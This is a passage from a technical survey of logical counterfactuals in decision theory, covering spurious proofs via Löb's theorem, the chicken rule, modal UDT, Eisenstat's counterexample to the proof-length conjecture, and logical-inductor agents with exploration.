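This world gives 5 whatever the agent does, so the mistake does no harm there. It can do harm if the agent adds up results from several worlds, as Wei Dai's agent does when its utility function is a sum. Let a second world give 8 for action 10 and 5 for action 5, and suppose the agent tries these correct values first. If PA proves that agent() is not 10, the agent calculates totals of 5 + 5 = 10 for action 5 and 0 + 8 = 8 for action 10, so it returns 5. By Löb's theorem, PA again does prove that agent() is not 10. The real totals are 10 for action 5 and 13 for action 10, so an agent that had correctly ignored the first world would have returned 10 and gained 3 more.

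For a false negative, return to the five-and-ten program, which calls the agent and pays 10 for action 10 and 5 otherwise. This time the agent tries 5 first for both actions and breaks ties in favour of 5:

1. Suppose PA proves that agent() is not 10.
2. Then PA also proves "agent() = 10 implies world() = 5", and the agent records 5 for action 10.
3. It records 5 for action 5 as well, which is correct.
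4. The values are equal, so it returns 5, and agent() is not 10.

PA proves by Löb's theorem that agent() is not 10. The agent finds the same value for both actions and concludes that its output makes no difference to a world that calls it directly. If it discards worlds on this basis, it has no reason to reconsider this one.

The tie-breaking rule determines the result. If the agent had broken ties in favour of 10, the supposition in step 1 would have led it to return 10. PA is sound, so it can't prove that agent() is not 10 if proving it would make the agent return 10. The agent would therefore have found no proof that action 10 yields 5, gone on to find the correct value of 10, and taken the ten dollars.

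More computation could help a reasoner that has missed a scrambled copy of itself, but it wouldn't correct the false negative in the five-and-ten world, because the agent there already has an oracle for provability and the misleading theorem is true.

### A little uncertainty about one's own action

A common objection is that no real agent can be certain what it will do. Even an agent that knows its source code perfectly can't be sure the hardware will run it correctly. If every action has a nonzero probability, the agent can calculate what to expect given each one without dividing by zero.

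An agent's expectation about an action can be well defined and still mislead the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, it should expect to be damaged, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. Suppose the best action is taking the ten-dollar bill and the damage would cost 8 dollars. Taking the ten then appears to be worth only 2 dollars, so the agent takes the five. Its expectation is accurate for the rare cases in which it takes the ten, but it includes damage from the cosmic rays that cause that choice, and the agent needs to know only the choice's effects.

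An agent may still find the spurious proof when it is uncertain about its situation. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual argument for the case in which it does.

A commenter on *Decision Theory* proposed a more careful version, in which the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and never sets one to zero. It looks for a proof that its utility depends on these probabilities in a certain way. Suppose it found a proof that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 0. It would then take 10 with a tiny probability ε and take 5 with probability 1 − ε. According to the proof, its average utility would be 5(1 − ε), or 5 − 5ε. The real average would be 5(1 − ε) + 10ε, or 5 + 5ε. Acting on the proof would show it to be false, so "if it is provable, then it is true" no longer holds and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

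Garrabrant replied that this was exploration, because the agent does sometimes take the ten dollars. Uncertainty alone would be worse, since an agent that never took the ten would have no justification for being uncertain. But exploration is risky when actions are irreversible, such as shutting oneself off, and it can also mislead the agent. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unforeseen or unpunished, so the applicant could conclude from exploration that stealing is worthwhile. But an applicant who steals as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job.

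Garrabrant also showed how the Löbian argument can return when the agent has a copy. Two agents with the same code each face the five-and-ten problem, and a checker gives both of them 0 if they act differently. Let p be the probability that an agent takes the ten. If its twin always does the same, its average payment is 5 + 5p. If the twin takes the five, the average is 5 − 5p, because every mismatch pays 0. Garrabrant argued that the agent could prove both formulas, using Löb's theorem for the second. The proposal didn't specify what to do with two conflicting formulas, so he assumed that the agent would default to taking the five. Both twins then take the five, as the Löbian argument requires.

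The commenter answered that each twin has its own random bit, so neither can prove that the twins always act alike. If each intends to take the ten, the chance that both do is (1 − ε)², and the expected payment is almost 10. This answer depends on how the two copies' random bits are related. Slepnev had already identified that difficulty in 2012, when a commenter suggested a small random chance that the agent would change its mind.

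In Newcomb's problem, the agent's code runs once for the prediction and once for the choice. If both runs use the same random variable, an accidental change affects both, and comparing the results leads the agent to take one box. But whoever wrote the world program has then told the agent where its copies are by giving both runs the same variable. If the runs use independent variables, an accidental change in the choice carries no information about the prediction, and the agent follows something like causal decision theory. Slepnev concluded that the agent would then have to find the best action by answering the same logical question as before. Randomness can prevent some spurious proofs, but the agent still has to work out which other computations in the world depend on its output.

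## Repairs to proof search, and why the answers remain unstable

If PA proves both the genuine consequence of an action and a spurious one, it also proves that the agent won't take that action. Proof search would therefore be safe from spurious counterfactuals if PA could never prove that the agent rejects an available action. The best-known repair achieves this by having the agent take any action that PA proves it won't take.

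### The chicken rule

The chicken rule tells the agent to take an action at once if there is a proof that it will not take it. The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov first worked out the rule for agents with a limited search. When Slepnev later described a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov saw that the rule gave a much neater result there, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents it. In outline:

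```
def agent():
    for a in actions:
        if PA proves "agent() is not a":
            return a
    for a in actions:
        find a u such that PA proves "agent() = a implies world() = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

If the second loop finds no value for some action, the agent gives up without choosing.

The agent uses its halting oracle only to ask whether a search through all proofs in PA would ever find a proof of a given statement. A reader objected that a halting oracle can't answer questions about programs that call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the proof search is an ordinary program that doesn't call the oracle. The statement to be proved mentions agent(), which does call it, but proving the statement in PA requires only weak assumptions about those calls, such as that the same question always gets the same answer.

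Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take some action. The agent would then take the first action on its list for which PA proved this, so PA would have proved a false statement. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so PA proves neither that agent() is not 1 nor that it is not 2.

PA therefore proves at most one utility for each action. This means that in Newcomb's problem PA can prove only the genuine values, so the agent takes one box.

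The same argument corrects both errors the counterfactual test made in the five-and-ten examples. In the world that always returns 5, PA proves that both actions yield 5 and proves no other value for either, so the test is negative. In the world that pays 10 for action 10 and 5 otherwise, PA proves exactly those two values, so the test is positive. The order of the search doesn't matter, because the search can find only one value for each action.

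### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev first wrote that violating the rule would make the proof system inconsistent, and corrected this to "unsound" when a reader objected. The difference affects what the agent does. Let PA* be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is PA*, because PA can't refute the new axiom, but PA* is unsound because that axiom is false.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem uses PA* and checks action 1 first. PA* proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, and therefore that every statement has one, including "agent() is not 1". So PA* proves that the chicken rule makes the agent return 1, and hence that agent() is not 2. But PA* is consistent, so it has no proof that agent() is not 1. The agent therefore passes over action 1, finds the proof that agent() is not 2, and takes both boxes under the chicken rule, without considering the boxes. If it had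 checked action 2 first, it would have taken one box. Commenters on Slepnev's post derived the general form of this result.

PA can't prove that the rule works, since that would require PA to prove its own soundness. Someone who wants to verify the agent's behaviour has to use a stronger system, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

### What the rule leaves undone

The agent needs a provable utility for every action. In a prisoner's dilemma between players with different payoffs or different code, PA may not prove a utility for some actions. A commenter suggested counting any missing utility as 0. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work, but he didn't want to call it optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility.

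Nesov thought at first that the chicken rule had solved an old problem, because it gives a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including the ones the agent rejects. He then noticed an easy way to get the same result, which is to replace the agent throughout the world program with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. But that would require finding every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem. The chicken rule doesn't require this replacement, but it still relies on PA's ability to recognise the agent's copies.

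### Choosing the search order

Benson-Tilsen's agent, which took the five dollars because the first utility it tried for the ten-dollar bill was 0, has no separate chicken rule. He worked out which search orders are harmful under these conditions:

- The utility depends only on the action the agent takes, not on the code or reasoning behind it.
- PA can prove the true consequence of each action.
- The agent has an oracle for provability, so it finds a proof whenever one exists.

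For each action, the agent then records either the true utility or the first utility it tries. If PA proves that the agent won't take the action, PA also proves that taking it implies any given utility, so the agent records the first one it tries. Otherwise PA proves the implication only for the true utility, so the agent records that.

With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first value tried for the better action is lower than both numbers for the worse one. The table applies this to the five-and-ten problem.

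| First value tried for the five | First value tried for the ten | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Five |
| 3 | 4 | Ten |
| 8 | 4 | Five |
| 8 | 6 | Ten |

The agent in the third row takes the five by the usual Löbian argument, because if it proved that it won't take the ten, it would record 4 for the ten and at least 5 for the five.

In the second row, the low guess for the five prevents this. Suppose the agent took the five. It must have recorded 4 for the ten, since recording the true value would have made it take the ten. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the five, the agent would record 3 for the five, which is less than 4, so it would not take it. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the five, contradicting the supposition that it did. The agent therefore takes the ten. Raising the first guess for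 the five from 3 to 8 costs the agent five dollars, although both guesses are wrong and the world has not changed.

Benson-Tilsen proved that when there are more than two actions, exactly one survives all such comparisons. A single pass through the list finds it, so anyone who knows the true utilities and the first guesses can predict which action the agent will take.

The safe method is to try the highest possible utility first for every action. If utilities have no upper limit, the agent can start with a made-up value that counts as larger than any number. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would record the made-up value for that action and then take an action with that record. Since the value is false, PA would have proved something false about an action the agent takes. Starting with the made-up value therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. When any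 number could be a utility, starting this way for every action is also the only order that guarantees the best action. If the lowest of the first guesses is finite, another action's true utility may exceed it, and the action with the low guess may be better still.

Benson-Tilsen nevertheless found the strategy unappealing, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also thought it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the strategy. The strategy also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. An agent might take any action it gives probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only force the probability up to an infinitesimal.

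### Modal versions

Modal UDT also searches from the best outcome down. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves of any particular action that it leads to that outcome, and it takes the first such action. If it finds none, it takes a default action. The name comes from provability logic, a modal logic in which □ means "PA proves". Researchers can use this logic to calculate, without listing any proofs, what such an agent does in a world described in terms of actions, outcomes and provability.

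An optimality theorem shows that modal UDT does as well as possible in any world where the outcome provably depends only on the action, if it uses strong enough axioms. These axioms extend PA with statements about consistency. How strong they must be depends on the world, so the designer can't choose one system in advance that works for all such worlds.

An agent can choose well even when a counterfactual test based on its proofs gives the wrong answer. Suppose modal UDT faces the five-and-ten problem and first checks whether PA proves that taking the ten yields 10. PA does, so the agent takes the ten. PA can verify this short run, so it also proves that the agent doesn't take the five. It therefore proves "agent() = 5 implies world() = 10", because the premise is false. Anyone who reads the consequences of both actions from what PA proves will find 10 for each, and may conclude that the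 world doesn't depend on the agent. *Third-person counterfactuals* traces a similar gap in its own optimality result to the lack of an explicit chicken step.

### The alternatives as non-standard models

The chicken rule ensures that PA doesn't refute the supposition that the agent takes a rejected action. Benja Fallenstein examined what this supposition then describes.

A model of PA is a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold. The natural numbers are one model. Non-standard models also contain elements larger than every natural number. PA proves exactly the statements that hold in every model. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, "PA is consistent" is false in some model. In that model, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't encode an actual finite list of formulas.

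For an agent that relies on provability, an action leads to a utility if world() returns that utility in every model where agent() returns that action. These models serve as the agent's alternative possibilities. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box in the natural numbers, so every model in which it takes both is non-standard. The agent has the same code in those models, and only the chicken rule can make it act differently. In each of them, a non-standard element counts as a proof that the agent won't take both boxes, and the rule then makes the agent take both.

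This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where the world program uses only the agent's output. Fallenstein's counterexample is a world that also asks what PA can prove about the agent:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 0 if PA proves "agent() is not 1" else 10
    return 5
```

A program that always returns 1 gets 10 here, because PA has no proof that it returns anything else. In every model where an agent that uses the chicken rule returns 1, it does so because PA appears to prove that it won't, and in those models world() returns 0. PA therefore proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 0", so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Fallenstein worked out the proof for modal UDT, where the descending search has the effect of the chicken rule.

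An agent with stronger axioms does better in this world, but someone can write a corresponding world for the stronger axioms. Every agent is known to do badly in some world designed against it. Fallenstein was more concerned that nothing reveals the mistake. If a world rewards action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 when it isn't, PA can't prove what either action leads to, and the agent at least has a visible gap in its knowledge. In Fallenstein's example, PA proves exactly one utility for each action, just as it does when the method works.

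### The conjecture about short proofs

In Newcomb's problem, the genuine implications can be proved in a few lines, while a proof of a spurious one has to go through the agent's code. At a decision theory workshop held by MIRI, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that, in general, if the shortest proof of "p implies q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "p implies not-q", then q is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of p. Garrabrant left "legitimate" and "much shorter" undefined. An exact definition of "legitimate" would have solved many of the field's open problems, but people can often recognise a legitimate counterfactual without one. Most participants expected the conjecture to fail, but they had trouble finding a counterexample and began calling it the "Trolljecture".

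Sam Eisenstat found one, which he simplified in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In the notation used here, the programs are:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so most people would say that the agent would get 10 if it returned 1. But PA proves that it would get 0. To see why, add to PA the assumption that agent() returns 1 and world() does not return 0, and call the resulting system T. The following argument takes place inside T:

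1. The agent returns 1 and world() does not return 0, so PA is consistent, as the code of world() shows.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10".
3. PA can check that proof and read the agent's code, so PA also proves "agent() = 1", and therefore "world() = 10".
4. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove "agent() = 1 implies world() = 0".
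5. PA therefore doesn't refute the assumption that was added to it, so T is consistent.

T has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the added assumption, and so proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 0".

If PA is sound, it doesn't also prove that action 1 yields 10. Such a proof would make the agent return 1, and world() would then have to return both 0 and 10. So the agent returns 2 and gets 5.

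PA has no proof that action 1 leads to something other than 0, because in a model where PA is inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds trivially and the agent gets 0. Since the wrong consequence has a proof and its opposite doesn't, the conjecture classifies it as legitimate. By the same reasoning, the claim that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent returned 1 would also be legitimate.

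The version with a limited search fits the conjecture more closely, because PA can prove both that action 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10. If the agent considers only proofs up to length n, the argument for 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can prove that action 1 yields 10 by writing out the agent's run, showing that it returns 2, and then using the false supposition that it returns 1. This proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and returned 1. The shorter proof therefore gives the wrong answer, while the longer one reaches the right answer only because a false supposition implies anything.

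One defence of the answer 0 is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, but PA can't prove it, so an agent reasoning in PA might regard PA's consistency as under its control. Eisenstat found this hard to accept. A reasoner that lacks information about consistency should have no firm view of what action 1 leads to, yet PA gives the less plausible answer. It does so because step 2 of the argument infers from the action that the search must have succeeded. Similar reasoning appears in the Troll Bridge problem.

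### Adding a premise

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding the consistency of PA as a premise. The premises "PA is consistent" and "agent() = 1" contradict arithmetic, so every statement can be proved from them, but some proofs are longer than others. The post gives each statement a score between 0 and 1. The score is close to 1 if the statement's shortest proof from the premises is much shorter than its negation's. "World() returns 10" follows in a few lines from the world program, while its negation apparently requires a proof of Gödel's second theorem, so the score is near 1, as it should be.

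If the supposition quickly leads to a contradiction, no score can get close to 0 or 1, because every statement and its negation have short proofs. The post suggests that this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because refuting that supposition takes a very long proof, but not about what would follow from an obvious absurdity. The post notes an exception in naive set theory, where mathematicians reasoned sensibly for years although its axioms lead to Russell's paradox in a few steps.

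The revised conjecture failed too. Eisenstat found another counterexample, according to a note now at the top of the post. Even in the case the conjecture handles, someone has to know to hold consistency fixed. Drescher's question about Newcomb's problem had the same form, because the reasoner had to decide whether to keep "agent() = agent2()" or "agent2() = 1".

Values based on proof length also don't behave like probabilities. *Counterfactual Induction*, which builds them into a method for pricing mathematical statements, gives an example with four events, exactly one of which will happen. The scoring rules allow a value of about 1/2 for every set of one, two or three events. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A trader buys one share in each of the four statements of the form "one of these three events will happen", at a total cost of 2. Whichever event happens belongs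 to three of the four sets, so the trader receives 3 and gains 1. Probabilities for these four statements would have to add up to 3, so they could not match the values. The post therefore uses a looser kind of measure, in which the value of "A or B" can be less than the sum of the values of A and B even when A and B cannot both happen.

### Axioms, wording and limits

Eisenstat's agent switches to action 1 if it searches for proofs in PA plus the true axiom that PA is consistent, because it can then prove directly from the code of world() that action 1 gives 10. If the world program instead tests the consistency of this stronger system, the original argument applies again and the agent goes back to taking 5.

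A change in how the world is written can have the same effect. PA is consistent, so replacing the line that tests for consistency with "return 10" doesn't change what world() returns for either action. But the agent that searches in PA now finds its proof and takes action 1. An agent with an oracle and a sound chicken rule gets the same results from two world programs if PA proves that they return the same value, because any proof about one can be turned into a proof about the other. Eisenstat's two versions also return the same value for each action as far as we can tell, but PA can't prove that they agree under the assumption that agent() returns 1.

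Without an oracle, the agent can apply the chicken rule only to proofs below some length. This rules out short proofs that it won't take an action, but longer ones still exist, because the agent stops and its run can be written out as a proof in PA. The agent's decisions then depend on the length limit again. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent with a time limit that looks for guaranteed minimum payoffs, such as "agent() = 1 implies world() is at least 1,000,000". Like Slepnev's first agent, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the limit is high enough.

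Measuring proofs more cleverly doesn't remove this dependence. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested calling an implication "silly" if its shortest proof works by refuting its first half or proving its second half. Slepnev replied that adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer than others would defeat this criterion and create new Löbian traps. Any guarantee of good behaviour would have to depend on the details of how the system lists its proofs, and he knew of no formal way to describe them.

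### When the agent can compute the prediction

In Drescher's puzzle "Agent simulates predictor", the agent in Newcomb's problem is powerful enough to simulate the predictor step by step and work out what it will do. The prediction then looks like a settled fact, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal version, which it credits to Slepnev, and compares it with a case that turns out well. Both cases use PA and ZFC. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so a reasoner using ZFC can trust what PA proves. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first such action it finds.

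In the successful case, the predictor searches all PA proofs for one that settles what the agent does, and fills the closed box if it finds that the agent takes one box. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to a large limit N. Since this search ends, the agent's run can be written out as a PA proof of its decision. PA is sound, so it doesn't prove any other decision. ZFC has a short proof of both facts, so the agent can prove that the box is full if and only if it takes one box. It therefore proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff, and takes one box.

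Now swap the two systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all the proofs of PA. This time the predictor's search is the one that ends, so PA can write it out and prove what the prediction is:

- If the prediction is one box, PA proves that the closed box is full, so taking both yields 1,001,000. The agent takes both.
- If the prediction is both boxes, PA proves that the closed box is empty, so taking both yields 1,000 and taking one yields 0. The agent takes both.

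This argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor foresees that the agent takes both boxes. The agent gets 1,000, even though it can search far more proofs than the predictor.

The counterfactual test still gives a positive result for the world as a whole, because the agent proves that taking one box yields 0 and taking both yields 1,000. But if the agent considers only what the closed box contains, it finds the box empty whether it supposes taking one box or both. It misses its influence on the prediction and reasons about the choice like a causal decision theorist. The chicken rule can't fix this, because it only stops PA from proving what the agent itself will output, and the prediction is the output of another program.

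A possible defense of the agent's choice is that PA can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so an agent reasoning in PA has no guarantee that the prediction will be correct. A commenter who raised this point was still troubled that 0 is the only payoff PA proves for taking one box. If the agent can't trust the predictor, one would expect it to prove no payoff for one box, or several spurious ones.

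The failure doesn't depend on the predictor's limited search. In *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, the predictor has an oracle for everything ZFC proves and the agent has an even more powerful oracle, but the agent again takes both boxes.

A natural remedy is for the agent to think less. It may even be able to prove that acting on a long simulation of the predictor will leave it with only 1,000 dollars, but proof-searching agents of this kind cannot act on this conclusion by ignoring the longer proofs. An agent that stopped early would have to stop soon enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough to have established that the predictor is reliable. Löb's theorem limits proofs of bounded length, so probably no stopping point meets both conditions.

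## Logical inductors as a source of non-trivial answers

A proof search with a limit either finds a proof or finds nothing, but people can also judge how likely a computation is to give a particular result. Someone who has never worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi can still think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic settles but that the reasoner has not yet computed or proved. An agent that is uncertain about its own output can suppose different outputs without contradicting anything it knows, so probabilities offer another way to run the counterfactual test.

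Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because an implication with a true second half is true. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem.

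### Prices on sentences

In this theory, every sentence of arithmetic is like a stock whose shares are worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written Pₙ, is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A price of 75 cents for "agent() = 1" means the reasoner gives this output a probability of 75%. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it may list everything PA can prove in at most n characters.

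The traders are programs. Each day a trader takes the prices so far as input and outputs how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

A trader's holdings have a value under each way of calling sentences true or false that respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader will have risked about 50 dollars, and it gains 50 cents on every purchase from then on. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

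A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If PA proves "p or q" but neither p nor q, and shares of p and q sell for 20 and 30 cents, then one of each costs 50 cents in total and the pair is worth at least a dollar.

The definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It could buy the sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would stop the trading. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. An agent that acts on an inductor's prices creates the same kind of circularity, because its output depends on the prices of sentences about its output.

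Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm. It combines more and more traders into a single large one and sets each day's prices so that this trader has nothing to gain. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

### What the prices learn

Several properties follow from the criterion because a trader could exploit any market that lacked them. First, the price of each sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. Second, the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution. Theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probability that either of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities.

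An algorithm could achieve much of this by waiting for proofs. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program prg(n) always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes a very long time to run, and PA has no general proof of the pattern. For each n, the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and has a proof, which may consist of the whole run. The inductor's price for the n-th sentence on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar.

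This property, called provability induction, applies to disguised copies of an agent. Suppose we have agent programs A₁, A₂, … and world programs W₁, W₂, …, where each Wₙ contains a scrambled copy of Aₙ and returns its output. If "Wₙ() = Aₙ()" is provable for every n, and a fast program can write down these sentences, then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows. The inductor can therefore come to treat the scrambled program as a copy of Aₙ long before anyone finishes the proof for Wₙ.

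The inductor can remain uncertain about Aₙ() itself in the meantime. If the outputs follow no pattern that an efficient trader can use, it learns only their frequency, just as it assigns a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being 7.

None of these theorems guarantees anything about the price on a given day. If a price tends to 1, then for any margin of error there is some day after which the price stays within that margin, but the theorem does not limit how late that day may be. The criterion only rules out unlimited profits, so an inductor can have absurd prices for the first million days. In *Understanding Trust*, a paper on when agents would leave their own decision rules unchanged, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) remark that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". Garrabrant and colleagues listed reasonable answers to counterpossible questions among the properties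 one would want in a reasoner, and called their algorithm's performance on this point interesting but unclear.

### The test with probabilities

The probability that a world program W returns u, given that the agent program A returns a, is

P(W = u | A = a) = P(W = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

In this form of the test, the agent's algorithm counts as appearing in W if P(W = u | A = a) differs from P(W = u | A = b) for some outputs a and b and some result u. Prices on any finite day contain errors, so in practice the difference has to exceed some threshold.

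The supposition "A = a" is now harmless as long as the agent does not know what it will do. Demski and colleagues stress that the agent's name for its own policy is a symbol in its own language. "I do a" is a contradiction only for someone who already knows that the agent does something else.

As an invented example, suppose A and W each return 1 or 2. One version of W contains a disguised copy of A, which the inductor has recognised with 90% confidence in its answer, and the other contains nothing related to A.

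| Outputs | Probability, world with a disguised copy | Probability, unrelated world |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, W = 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A = 1, W = 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A = 2, W = 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A = 2, W = 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In both worlds P(A = 1) is 0.5. In the world with the copy, the probability that W returns 1 is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 given that A returns 1, and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 given that A returns 2. These probabilities differ, so the test is positive. In the unrelated world both probabilities are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the test is negative.

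Conditional probabilities also avoid the fault that Benja Fallenstein found in probabilities of material implications, because they count only the cases in which A returns the supposed output. If the world always returns 5, the conditional probability of W = 5 is 1 under either output, so the false positive from the five-and-ten examples disappears. However, this requires both outputs to have nonzero probability, and a good agent tends to violate that condition as it learns which output it will return.

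### Actions that the agent does not take

As an agent becomes sure that it will not return 2, P(A = 2) tends to zero, and small errors in the prices cause large errors in the conditional probability P(W = 1 | A = 2). Suppose P(A = 2) is 0.5 and P(W = 1 and A = 2) should be 0.05. If the price of the conjunction is too high by 0.001, the conditional probability rises from 0.1 to 0.102. If P(A = 2) is instead 0.002 and the conjunction should be priced at 0.0002, the same error raises the conditional probability from 0.1 to 0.6.

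Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that the error can last forever. His agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and takes the bill with the higher expected utility according to a logical inductor. He builds the inductor in the usual way, except that one trader begins with most of the money. This trader makes the ten-dollar bill look worse than the five by placing conditional bets, which return the stake if the condition turns out to be false.

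The agent therefore takes the five. The trader loses no money, because its bets about taking the five were accurate and its bets about taking the ten are void, so it can do the same in the next round. The other traders have too little money to move the prices much. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, but the agent takes five dollars every time. Garrabrant regarded spurious counterfactuals in proof search as another form of the same problem.

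A commenter proposed adding traders before each decision so that the market would treat every action as possible and the dishonest trader would lose money. The reply was that a bet conditional on an action is void if the agent doesn't take that action, however likely it seemed beforehand, so the trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes it.

Another reply was that this particular example is easy to solve. PA proves that taking the ten yields 10, so an inductor will value the ten correctly if it immediately gives probability 1 to proved sentences and respects their simple logical consequences. This helps only when the agent can prove what its actions lead to. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses the five-and-ten problem to illustrate situations where the agent can't prove this and has to generalise from earlier cases.

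To avoid dividing by the probability of the action, *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (Benson-Tilsen) gives every trader a possible action as an extra input. The traders' orders for each action determine a separate, complete set of prices, so the agent can compare the sets even if it is certain to reject one of the actions. After the agent acts, the algorithm evaluates the traders by their predictions for the action taken.

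Predictions about the action the agent doesn't take again go untested. A trader may predict 5 for taking the five and 0 for taking the ten. If the agent believes these predictions and takes the five, only the first is tested, and it is correct. Benson-Tilsen offered the scheme as a natural baseline and wrote that it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals.

### What exploration measures

The agent can make bets on every action count by taking each one with some small probability ε, whatever its expectations. The inductor then has data about each action from earlier rounds, and the dishonest trader loses money whenever the agent takes the ten while exploring. In the repeated five-and-ten problem, the agent comes to take the ten in almost every round.

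Garrabrant saw a more serious problem than the danger of random actions. The agent can now take the ten either because it expects that to yield the most or because its exploration step selected it, and these two ways of taking the ten may have different effects. For instance, one may take longer than the other or be easier for others to predict.

Suppose the agent receives the value of its bill plus 100 times the probability that the inductor assigned to the agent taking the five. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that has exactly the same information as the agent. If the agent takes the five in 99% of rounds, the inductor's probability is about 0.99, so taking the five pays 104 and taking the ten pays 109. If it takes the ten in 99% of rounds, the payments are 6 for the five and 11 for the ten. The ten is always better by 5, so the agent learns to take it and receives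 11 in most rounds instead of 104.

The inductor's data are correct, but they only show what happens when the agent explores at random, and the agent needed to know what follows from being the kind of agent that takes the five. The inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the prediction is the same whichever bill an exploring agent takes. The test is therefore negative when applied to the prediction alone, even though the prediction is only about the agent.

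The same happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts by cooperating, its random defections surprise the opponent and earn high payoffs, so the agent learns to defect more often. The opponent notices and also defects more often, but the agent sees no connection between this and its own choice in any particular round.

### Correlation and excess knowledge

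A conditional probability shows that two outputs are correlated, which can happen for several reasons. Suppose A and W are related only because both usually match the output of a third computation, C, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If each matches C 95% of the time, independently of the other, W returns 1 with probability 0.905 given A = 1 and 0.095 given A = 2. These probabilities are close to those for the disguised copy. The digit of pi that happened to decide an agent's choice was the extreme case, in which the match was perfect.

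A natural reply is to condition on C as well. Given C = 1, the probability that W returns 1 is 0.95 whatever A returns, so W no longer appears to depend on A. But the reasoner has to know which facts it may hold fixed, as it did with the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and logical induction does not specify them.

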